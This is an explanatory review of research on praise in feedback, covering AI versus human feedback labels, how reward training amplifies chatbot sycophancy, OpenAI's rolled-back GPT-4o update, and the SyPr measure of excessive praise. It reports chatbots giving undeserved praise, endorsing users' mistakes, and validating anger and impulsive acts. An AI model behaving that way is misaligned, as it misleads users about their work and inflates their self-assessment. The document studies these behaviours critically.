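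O'Rourke and colleagues acknowledge that players may have been less motivated on the difficult level because it gave no brain points. That would fit Deci and colleagues' finding that people often do less of a task in their free time after being rewarded for it, although they found that praise had the opposite effect. The game combined rewards, praise and a lesson about the brain, so we can't attribute all of the 29 extra seconds to praise.

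The follow-up, also called *Brain Points* (2016), tested the parts of the package separately by giving 25,000 children five versions of the game. Removing the animations about the brain raised the median playing time from 2.54 minutes to 3.01, because many children quit while the animations were running. Removing the points instead lowered the median to 2.21 minutes.

In another version, the points arrived at random intervals with the message "Working Hard", regardless of what the child was doing. These children played for a median of 2.19 minutes and used the rewarded strategies less often than children whose points depended on what they did. The random points also came more than twice as often, so they may have become tiresome. But the result is what Henderlong and Lepper would expect from human praise, because children who are told they are working hard whatever they do have little reason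 to do anything differently.

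## Does the same feedback motivate less when people believe an AI wrote it?

People usually rate feedback lower when they believe an AI wrote it. It is less clear whether they also try less hard, and the experiments so far have not shown that they learn less. Most of these experiments used feedback that mixed compliments with corrections, so they don't isolate the effect of praise. The main exception gave some students praise and others none. Praise made little difference to their work, whether they thought it came from an instructor or a computer.

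### Separating the source from the words

*Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) compared feedback written separately by an instructor and an AI. Students thought well of both but found the instructor's feedback more useful, and it improved their scores on a programming task more. Because the comments differed, the students may have been responding to better advice rather than to the person giving it.

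AI and human feedback can also differ in how much praise they contain. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Guo and Wang that compared ChatGPT's comments on argumentative essays with those of Chinese teachers. ChatGPT gave more instructions and more praise, while the teachers often gave more information and asked more questions. If students worked harder after reading ChatGPT's comments, the extra praise could be the reason, and the same praise might work just as well from a teacher.

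Kaliisa and colleagues pooled 41 studies, with 4,813 students in total, that compared AI feedback with feedback from teachers or other students. Students who received AI feedback performed slightly better afterwards (g = 0.25, where g is d corrected for small samples), but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). The difference in how much students improved from their starting point was not significant either (g = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.37 to 1.1).

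This doesn't mean that AI and human feedback are equally good. Kaliisa and colleagues warn against that reading, although they also call the result evidence that AI is "no less effective than human feedback". They estimate that a new study could plausibly find an effect on performance anywhere from −0.87 to 1.37, a range that includes AI feedback being much worse or much better than human feedback. The studies varied widely. Twenty used rule-based programs such as grammar checkers, and only five used generative AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers searched for studies in January 2024, so the results are little evidence about recent chatbots.

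The results on motivation varied too much to pool. For example, of two studies of students' attitudes to learning, one found an effect of 0.66 in favour of AI and the other found an effect of 0.71 against it.

Researchers can give everyone the same feedback and change only the label that says whether a person or an AI wrote it, so that differences in the comments can't affect the results. Because they assign the labels at random, any reliable difference between the groups must come from the label. This method usually requires deceiving some participants, and it works only if people believe the label.

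### Praise on an essay exam

*Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) used this method with 464 college students, who wrote a 500-word essay for a psychology course and revised their drafts a week later. Before revising, one group saw detailed comments they thought the course instructor had written, another saw comments they thought an "intelligent computer system" had produced, and a third received no detailed comments. Within each group, some students saw a grade for the draft, some saw praise, some saw both and some saw neither.

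The praise was a short message above the other feedback, and its strength depended on the draft's score. Students who scored at least 80 out of 100 read "you made an excellent start with this essay", while those who scored below 70 read that it was a "good start". Every version included a note that there was still room for improvement.

The comments made a large difference. Among students who saw no grade, revised essays averaged 82.7 with comments labeled as the instructor's, 80.9 with comments labeled as the computer's, and 74.7 without comments. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between the two labels.

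Praise made little difference to the revised essays, adding about 0.4 points based on the published averages (p = 0.40). Its effect did not depend detectably on the source (p = 0.75). The experiment had only about 75 to 80 students for each combination of source and praise, so it would probably have missed a 2-point difference between praise from the instructor and praise from the computer. Even a difference that large would be small compared with the 6 to 8 points that detailed comments added.

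Praise also had no significant effect on self-efficacy (p = 0.70). It slightly lowered the motivation students reported after revising, from 49.1 to 47.3 on a scale from 8 to 56, a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. Again there was no sign that the source mattered (p = 0.50). The motivation questions included how important it had been to do well on the exam. Praised students may have rated this lower because they felt less anxious about the result, which would explain why their essays were no worse.

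Praise seemed more useful to students who also saw a grade. They averaged 79.3 with praise and 77.7 without it, while students who saw no grade averaged 79.1 with praise and 79.8 without. Lipnevich and Smith suggest that praise from the instructor softened the effect of the instructor's grade, but their data don't show that the instructor's praise did this better than the computer's (p = 0.19).

The source mattered more for grades. A grade from the instructor lowered the average revised score from 82.7 to 79.6, while a grade from the computer barely changed it (80.9 without, 80.4 with). Students may have felt judged by the instructor's grade but seen the computer's as just a measurement. Lipnevich and Smith describe their results as partial support for the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, because students improved about equally with either source but reacted differently to them.

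The two versions of the feedback differed slightly. The instructor's comments used the student's first name and sounded more certain. Where the instructor's version stated that an essay was missing two parts of a theory, the computer's version suggested that the student "may need to" discuss them. Some of the differences between instructor and computer could therefore come from tone.

### A human assistant who did not exist

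Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, looked at effort more directly. They recruited 148 adults online who had little or no programming experience and taught them to make interactive pictures with code. After each of the tutorial's four modules, participants submitted their code and received a technical comment and a creative one. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same template, but the comments varied because they were about each person's own code.

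Morris and Maes randomly assigned the participants to three conditions:

- 49 people saw feedback labelled as AI-generated after 5 seconds.
- 49 people saw feedback labelled as AI-generated after 60 seconds.
- 50 people saw feedback labelled as coming from a human teaching assistant after 60 seconds.

In the 25-person pilot study, also called *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), participants with a supposed human assistant waited about two minutes for feedback, while the AI group waited a few seconds. On one module, the group with the assistant spent an average of 18.9 minutes and the AI group 7.0. The longer wait may have made the assistant more believable, because people write more slowly than chatbots, but it also meant that the label wasn't the only difference between the groups.

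In the main study, people who waited a minute for AI feedback did not spend a significantly different amount of time on the tutorial than people who got it at once, but the wait led them to write more complex programs (d = 0.55, p = 0.008), perhaps because it gave them time to think. If the study had compared an instant AI with a slow human, this effect of the delay would have looked like a benefit of human feedback.

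To test the effect of the label, Morris and Maes compared the two groups that waited 60 seconds. From the group told that the assistant was human, they counted only the 27 people who believed this or were unsure. These people spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 seconds for people who knew the feedback came from an AI (d = 0.61, p = 0.013). They also kept the tutorial window active for longer. Their programs were not significantly longer or more complex, and they did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful.

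The result for time narrowly misses the significance threshold that Morris and Maes set in advance. They planned to test five measures of behaviour, and testing more measures makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. They therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, which gave 0.01. The p-value for time was 0.013, so the finding of extra effort is promising but needs repeating.

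The other 23 people in the human-assistant condition, or 46%, did not believe that a person had written their feedback. They spent less time on each module (d = 0.70) and wrote shorter (d = 0.82) and less complex (d = 0.77) programs than the people who knew they were getting delayed AI feedback. About 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

Morris and Maes suggest that people lose interest in a task when they suspect that a claim of human attention is false. If so, a human label helps only when people believe it, and an honest AI label is safer when they wouldn't. This could matter for teachers who send chatbot-drafted comments under their own name.

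### The problem with sorting people by belief

Random assignment makes groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Morris and Maes lost some of this similarity when they separated believers from disbelievers. They could remove sceptical people from the human-assistant group but not from the AI groups, where participants had no false claim to doubt.

This could produce the whole pattern even if the label had no effect. Suppose that 54% of the people in every group are keen and spend 948 seconds on a module, while the other 46% are less interested and spend 500. The average in every group would be:

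0.54 × 948 + 0.46 × 500 ≈ 742 seconds

If the keen people were also the ones who believed in the assistant, the believers would spend much more time on the task than the average person in the AI group, and the disbelievers much less. The human label would appear to have helped one half and harmed the other.

These figures are close to the real ones. The group with delayed AI feedback averaged 741 seconds, and the effect sizes Morris and Maes report imply that the disbelievers averaged roughly 500. So the 50 people assigned the human label seem to have spent about as long on the task, on average, as the people told they had an AI. This comparison preserves random assignment, and it gives no sign that the human label increased effort overall.

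Morris and Maes offer some evidence that believers and disbelievers started out alike. The two groups did not differ significantly in coding experience, use of AI, opinions of AI and human assistants, age or sex. But groups of 27 and 23 are too small to rule out moderate differences, and none of these measures shows how diligent people were or how much they wanted to learn. Morris and Maes asked about belief after the tutorial, so people who enjoyed it may have been more willing to believe that someone had been reading their work.

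Believers agreed more strongly than disbelievers that they would have made the same effort without anyone reviewing their code (an average of 4.11 versus 3.04). Morris and Maes take this as a sign that believing in a human reader increased intrinsic motivation, but people who were already motivated at the start would also answer this way. Believers and disbelievers reported feeling watched and judged to about the same degree, which is some evidence against the idea that believers worked longer because they felt observed.

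A better test would randomly vary how believable the assistant's existence is. For example, the researchers could pick half the participants at random to meet the assistant in a short video call. If that half then worked longer, the researchers could attribute the difference to the call rather than to how readily those participants believe what a website tells them.

Even that experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of praise, because the feedback in every condition combined encouragement with specific corrections. One participant, for example, received a compliment for having "created a charming house scene", then advice about its colours. The compliment, the advice or the thought that a human was reading could have kept people working. Separating these effects would require groups with and without compliments under each label, as in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment.

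### More revisions with an AI label

A smaller experiment found the opposite effect on effort. *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* reports on 52 advanced learners of Chinese who received identical AI-written feedback on an essay. Half thought it came from an experienced teacher and half from an AI. The students who thought an AI had written it made significantly more changes to their texts (p = 0.017), especially by replacing one wording with another.

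The paper suggests that students felt less judged by an AI and freer to act on its comments. This fits Lipnevich and Smith's finding that a grade did more harm when it seemed to come from the instructor. But more revisions don't necessarily make a better essay. Students may have changed less after a teacher's comments because they thought harder about them, or they may have accepted an AI's suggestions without much thought, as people often do with a spellchecker.

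Time spent and number of changes are both reasonable measures of effort, but one can rise without the other. The two experiments also involved different tasks and different people. They don't establish whether an AI label raises or lowers effort on average, so it is too early to tell teachers that students will work less if they know an AI is giving the feedback.

### Lower ratings for the same words

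The effect on people's opinions of the feedback is more consistent. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy (2025) had 472 university students evaluate feedback from humans and AI. When the students learned who had written it, their ratings of the AI's feedback fell and their preference for the human feedback grew. The pattern was similar across levels of study, genders and subjects. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 students at first rated feedback from a teacher and an AI about equally. Once they knew the source, they rated the AI's feedback lower and the teacher's higher.

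These students rated the same feedback twice, which may exaggerate the effect. Someone asked to rate a comment again after learning that an AI wrote it could guess that the researchers expect the rating to change. Experiments that show each person only one label avoid this problem, and their results are weaker. The learners of Chinese rated the supposed teacher's feedback higher on all seven scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Lipnevich and Smith's students did rate the instructor's comments as significantly more helpful than the computer's (6.06 versus 5.44 out of 7), though the difference in tone may have contributed.

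*Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) tested whether lower ratings of AI feedback are justified by scoring AI and human feedback against a detailed list of criteria. The two were of comparable quality, but students' ratings depended more on how credible they thought the source was than on how good the feedback was. Judging feedback this way can lead students to mistakenly dismiss a useful correction because an AI wrote it or trust a poor comment because a teacher did.

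Working adults also expect feedback from an AI to motivate them less. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine a performance review from their manager. The review included praise for meeting deadlines and a request to pay more attention to communication. Every employee read the same text, but the researchers told them that the manager had written it personally, had sent an AI's text unchanged, had checked and approved an AI's text, or had written it and then used AI to polish the wording.

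Employees responded less favourably to the review that came entirely from an AI than to the one that came entirely from the manager. They expected to feel worse, be less motivated and get on less well with the manager. A review that the manager wrote and an AI polished did about as well as one without any AI, so people may object less to AI wording than to the idea that their manager never formed an opinion of them. Employees' general anxiety about AI made little difference.

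These were predictions about an imaginary review, and people may not behave as they predict. The students in Lipnevich and Smith's study thought the instructor's comments were better but did not write significantly better essays with them. The learners of Chinese revised more after feedback that they rated, if anything, slightly lower. A company that used ratings to decide who should give feedback could choose a source that employees like but that doesn't lead them to put in more effort.

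### Praise and flattery from a source without motives

People may also see different motives behind a compliment from a machine than behind one from a human. *Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) compared compliments from service robots and human staff in shops. Across five studies, customers responded better to praise from human staff but better to flattery from robots.

Chai and colleagues explain this by the motives that customers infer. Customers thought a human flatterer was acting out of self-interest and a human who gave honest praise was acting for their benefit. They thought the robot had no motive in either case. A shop assistant who gushes about the jacket a customer is trying on probably wants to sell it, so the customer becomes suspicious. The same words from a robot don't arouse that suspicion, but customers also don't credit the robot with the goodwill they see in a person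 who offers honest praise.

Giving the robot a more human appearance did not change the motives people inferred, but drawing attention to its thought processes did. Customers then attributed more motivation to the robot and preferred praise over flattery more strongly, as they did with people. This may be relevant to chatbots that display their reasoning before they answer, although the result might not carry over because a shop robot is quite different from a chatbot.

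Chai and colleagues' results fit Mishra's finding that people take a computer's praise at face value, and they include a human flatterer, which the older computer experiments lacked. But a customer could enjoy a robot's flattery without believing it. They might like it because nothing depends on it, and leave the shop with the same opinion of their own taste.

Flattery from a robot may also lose its advantage if customers become suspicious of the company that installed it. Some participants in Ahmed and colleagues' study were similarly suspicious about why the robot that praised them was there.

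### Criticism from AI and human managers

Criticism could motivate employees more when it comes from an AI, because they have less reason to suspect it of a grudge. Wang, Long and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (2024). In the first, 128 people imagined that they worked in a call centre and read that their performance was below the departmental average. Those who received this message from an AI system were more motivated to improve than those who received it from a sales manager, averaging 5.49 compared with 4.94 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.43).

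The second experiment showed that the advantage depends on the task. Wang and colleagues asked 160 employees either to forecast a product's sales, which has a fairly objective answer, or to resolve a conflict between coworkers, which calls for more personal judgment. Either a human evaluator or an AI then told each employee that they were in the bottom 20%, regardless of what they had written. The table gives their average motivation to improve.

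| Task | Criticism from a human | Criticism from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | 4.60 | 5.71 |
| Resolving a conflict | 6.13 | 5.63 |

Criticism from the AI motivated people more than criticism from the human after the sales forecast but less after the conflict, and both differences were statistically significant. Most of this reversal came from responses to the human, which changed by more than 1.5 points between the tasks, while responses to the AI hardly changed. People seem to have welcomed a person's opinion on how to handle other people but resented, or at least discounted, a person's opinion on a calculation.

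Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to whom people blame for a poor result. Employees who blame themselves have a reason to improve, but those who blame a biased or incompetent evaluator don't. In the third experiment, differences in blame helped to explain why the more motivating source differed between tasks. The fourth found the same pattern using feedback based on people's actual performance. All four experiments measured motivation by asking people how much they wanted to improve, so they don't show whether anyone worked harder.

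Morris and Maes found no similar reversal when they compared technical with creative feedback. Participants rated the technical comments as more helpful under every label, and the gap did not depend significantly on whether they believed a human or an AI had written the comments (p = 0.22). The results could differ because Morris and Maes measured helpfulness rather than motivation, or because their participants received encouragement and advice rather than a bare statement that they had done badly.

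The results for criticism suggest that the effect of praise might also depend on the task. A student might find an AI's praise more encouraging than a teacher's for a proof, which the AI can check, and less encouraging for a poem, which the student hopes will move a human reader. But praise may not follow the same pattern as criticism, because people have much less reason to blame the evaluator when the feedback is good.

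## How much do chatbots praise, and how much of it is deserved?

When Vennemeyer and colleagues sent four chatbots messages from invented users, 68% to 88% of the replies contained some praise, and 12% to 32% contained more praise than the user seemed to deserve. Excessive praise was rare in chemistry and common in moral reasoning, where there is no answer key.

### Why training encourages praise

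Developers can use people's ratings to adjust a chatbot. The chatbot writes replies, the developers give each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The rewards often come from a second model, trained on thousands of cases in which people chose the better of two replies. If those people liked compliments, the second model will score compliments highly and the chatbot will learn to give more of them.

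Even a modest preference can have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of this training, in which

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β is how hard the developers push the model towards high rewards. Suppose a model includes a compliment in 20% of its replies, and a compliment adds 1 point to the reward. With β = 1 the share of replies with compliments rises to about 40%, and with β = 2 to about 65%.

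The formula applies to any feature of a reply, but Shapira and colleagues tested it on agreement with users' mistakes, not on praise. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Selecting replies by reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on ratings can therefore also make a chatbot more honest, depending on what the raters reward.

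Raters seem to have only a weak preference for sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

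Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices. The preferred reply was more often the more validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. Many of the larger margins came from cases where the user was right. For claims about the user's own actions and work, the category closest to praise, the margins were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points when the claims were valid, and 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5 points when nobody could check them.

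Developers also use AI models as judges, and these may encourage flattery more than human raters do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote replies to make them more sycophantic, adding phrases such as "your insightful question". AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make flattery worse.

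The instructions given to an AI judge also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model inappropriately went along with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria de-emphasised those values. The researchers chose values they expected to cause problems, so the average effect of such criteria is probably smaller.

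### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. A contributor to OpenAI's online forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model was calling users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI acknowledged the flattery in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

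By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

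The second statement, on 2 May, was more specific. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This explanation is plausible. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, and a thumbs-up comes from the person who received the compliment. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report, in either statement, retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

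OpenAI's checks before the release did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. Such a trial is bad at detecting flattery, since people may like being flattered. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model.

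### Later models

In the system card it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. These figures come from the company's own early tests with real users. They cover sycophancy in general, so praise alone may have fallen by more or less.

Some users then found GPT-5 too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model warmer with phrases such as "Good question" or "Great start", which it called "not flattery". The company's internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. But a model that says "Good question" in response to any question is flattering people, if only mildly.

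Outside evidence on whether chatbots have become less flattering is mixed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who thought the flattery was as bad as ever, although the journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") describes a Stanford study that tracked models' known weaknesses over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to go along with users had grown.

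Personalisation may work against improvements in training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The profile could have a similar effect on praise, but the researchers did not measure it separately.

### How to measure excessive praise

In June 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced SyPr, a measure that compares the praise in a reply with the praise the situation warrants, since counting compliments can't show how many are deserved.

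The first step is to measure the praise in the reply. An AI model labels each sentence as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. For each type of praise, the observed amount is a sum:

P = total strength of the sentences containing that type of praise

The second step estimates how much praise the user deserved. V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality one would expect from this user, both from 0 to 1. The warranted praise W depends on the difference between them:

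Δ = V − E

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Warranted praise therefore increases as people exceed expectations, but never goes above α. The other two parameters set where the curve rises and how steeply.

The last step finds the excess for each type of praise and adds the three together, using weights λ for how much each type matters:

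X = max(0, P − W)

SyPr = λ(person) × X(person) + λ(process) × X(process) + λ(outcome) × X(outcome)

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve the same sum, and a chatbot tells each "Great work!" The compliment is outcome praise with a strength of 0.6, and the parameters are α = 2, β₀ = −2, β₁ = 4 and λ(outcome) = 0.5. All these numbers are invented.

| | Child | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
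| Quality of the answer, V | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected quality, E | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Difference, Δ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Warranted praise, W | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Observed praise, P | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Excess, X | 0 | 0.26 |
| SyPr score | 0 | 0.13 |

The chatbot praised the child and the engineer in the same words. This was less praise than the child deserved, but too much for the engineer, who had done only slightly better than expected.

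Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the real parameters from their own judgments of whether praise in chatbots' replies was excessive. With those values, the child would warrant about 3.0 units of outcome praise and the engineer about 0.9. One "Great work!" of strength 0.6 would be acceptable for the engineer, but two would total 1.2 and be excessive. Because the measure adds up praise across sentences, a long reply with several mild compliments can score worse than a short one with one strong compliment.

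A good attempt that fails also earns little credit under the formula. In maths, a wrong answer scores 0 for quality, whatever the reasoning behind it, and the estimated formula for warranted praise is the same for all three types. Process praise for a sensible strategy could therefore count as excessive because of an arithmetic slip, although research on children often supports this kind of praise. The invented users in the maths test gave only their answers, so the problem matters less there than it would for a student who showed their working.

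### How often the praise was excessive

The test combined 20 situations in each subject with users ranging from a five-year-old to a professor. The users answered maths, chemistry and economics questions, made moral arguments of varying quality, or presented impressive-sounding nonsense such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as their own profound thoughts. With all the variations, the test gave each model 13,200 cases.

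| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |

By this measure, most replies that contained praise did not overpraise. About 16% of Claude's did, and about 37% of DeepSeek's. However, the first column includes mere acknowledgements such as "That's correct".

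The subject made more difference than the model. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of chemistry replies and 1.3% of economics replies, but in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. One user, supposedly a therapist, gave a shallow justification for a moral choice, and Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". The overall rates depend heavily on the mixture of subjects, so they don't measure how often excessive praise occurs in ordinary conversations.

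Most of the praise was for what the user had produced rather than their character or effort. The models most often overpraised insight, by describing ordinary ideas as unusually deep or original. Praise for completing a task successfully was much less likely to be excessive.

The user's ability had only a limited effect on how often the models gave praise. On maths and science questions, Claude praised about 68% of the least able users and 51% of the most able, while GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 55% and 60%. On moral arguments and supposedly profound statements, ability made little difference to any model's rate.

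Chatbots gave excessive praise more often when the user added "What do you think?" The rate rose from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen and from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek. A student who asks a chatbot what it thinks of an essay may therefore get a less accurate opinion than one who only pastes it in.

For GPT-5.4, the reported rate rose from 7.1% to 15.2%. Half the cases included the question and half did not, so the overall rate should be about 11.2%, not the reported 15.1%. The other three models' figures match their overall rates, so at least one of GPT-5.4's figures seems to be wrong. When people judged a sample of replies instead, they found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence doesn't show which of the two models flatters more.

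### How far to trust the measure

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested SyPr on replies they had not used to estimate its parameters, comparing its scores with their own judgments. They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen excessive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen appropriate one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

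SyPr scored 0.919, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.700 when the researchers asked it directly to judge how sycophantic the praise was. Adding up the observed praise, without considering what the user deserved, scored 0.851. So about two thirds of SyPr's advantage over just asking GPT-5.4 came from measuring praise sentence by sentence, and the rest came from accounting for the user and the quality of the work.

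These scores measure agreement with the researchers, whose standards may be unusual. To check this, the researchers asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to judge replies using only a definition of praise. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.742 and the teachers' was 0.581, but between teachers and researchers it averaged only 0.454. Against the teachers' judgments, SyPr's AUROC fell to 0.843, still above the plain judge's 0.699.

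People share some idea of excessive praise but disagree about many individual replies. Teachers in China or Japan, where praise is rarer, might call far more of the chatbots' praise excessive. Estimating new parameters from those teachers' judgments would change the percentages, even for the same replies.

The labels also can't show how much praise excellent work deserves, because the annotators marked only whether praise was excessive, not whether there was too little. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the least deserving tenth of GPT-5.4's cases to 8.12 in the most deserving tenth, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. This is good evidence that weak contributions get too much praise, but poor evidence that strong ones get too little, since the estimate of 8.12 could be far too high without conflicting with any of the labels.

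The results will also date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared in March, and developers have since released newer models.

### Praise in marking and reviewing

Chatbots include praise in feedback on student work even when nobody asks for it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) had seven models from 2024 assess lesson plans by 35 groups of trainee teachers in Italy. They instructed the models to assess the plans impartially against a list of criteria and not to express personal opinions. All 35 pieces of feedback they analysed contained praise. Some of it was surely deserved, but praise that appears every time can't help students tell good work from bad.

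*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes undeserved praise in AI feedback on statistics exams. The feedback began with "Good work" even when the answer was incorrect, then reminded the student to address every part of the question. A student might take this as encouragement, or might stop reading after the compliment.

The user's attitude can affect the feedback too. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were often more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when they said they disliked it. Those assistants date from 2023, but the experiment shows that their praise did not depend only on the work.

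*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that teachers often pass AI feedback on to students with little or no editing. A teacher who checks the feedback could remove undeserved compliments, but without editing, students would get as much praise as the model gives by default, possibly under their teacher's name.

Another check is to compare AI ratings of research papers with the ratings human experts gave the same work. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to two major AI conferences. Most models gave higher average ratings than the human reviewers. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were among the highest, exceeding the human reviewers' by 1.5 to 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. But GPT-5.4 rated papers from one conference about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

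Li and colleagues also found that the models overrated weaker papers in particular. This could be leniency, but a reviewer who can't tell good papers from bad and gives them all middling scores will also overrate the weak ones. The higher average ratings are better evidence of leniency, although human reviewers are an imperfect standard.

GPT-5.4 was strict as a reviewer but gave excessive praise in more than half of its replies about moral reasoning. For the review, it had detailed criteria and a rating scale, and had to identify weaknesses as well as strengths. The paper was also not presented as the user's own work. Either difference could explain the contrast. An experiment could separate them by giving a model the same paper and criteria and varying only whether the user claims to have written the paper.

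## Do praising chatbots inflate people's view of themselves?

A short conversation with a chatbot that takes people's side can make them surer of their opinions, surer that they behaved well, and more likely to rate themselves above average. It is much less clear that praise causes this, because in nearly every experiment the chatbot that flattered people also agreed with them or gave them facts that suited their view. Few researchers checked whether people's higher opinion of themselves was mistaken.

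Du and colleagues predict that praise from AI will raise self-efficacy at first, but that repeated and excessive praise will lead to overconfidence. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 0.26% of users expressed concern that ChatGPT's sycophancy inflated people's self-importance or distorted how they saw themselves. This small share doesn't show that the effect is rare, because people who have come to think too highly of themselves are unlikely to report it, though experiments can detect changes they miss.

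### Rating oneself above average

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to validate and affirm their view. Others discussed it with a disagreeable chatbot, instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, or with an unprompted chatbot, which had no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Before and after chatting, people rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment followed the same plan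 with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they had little reason to discount the flattery.

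The sycophantic chatbots in these two experiments validated people, agreed with them and gave them supporting facts, so any of these could have raised the self-ratings. People may conclude that they are clever when a partner who seems neutral accepts all their arguments, even without being told that they are clever.

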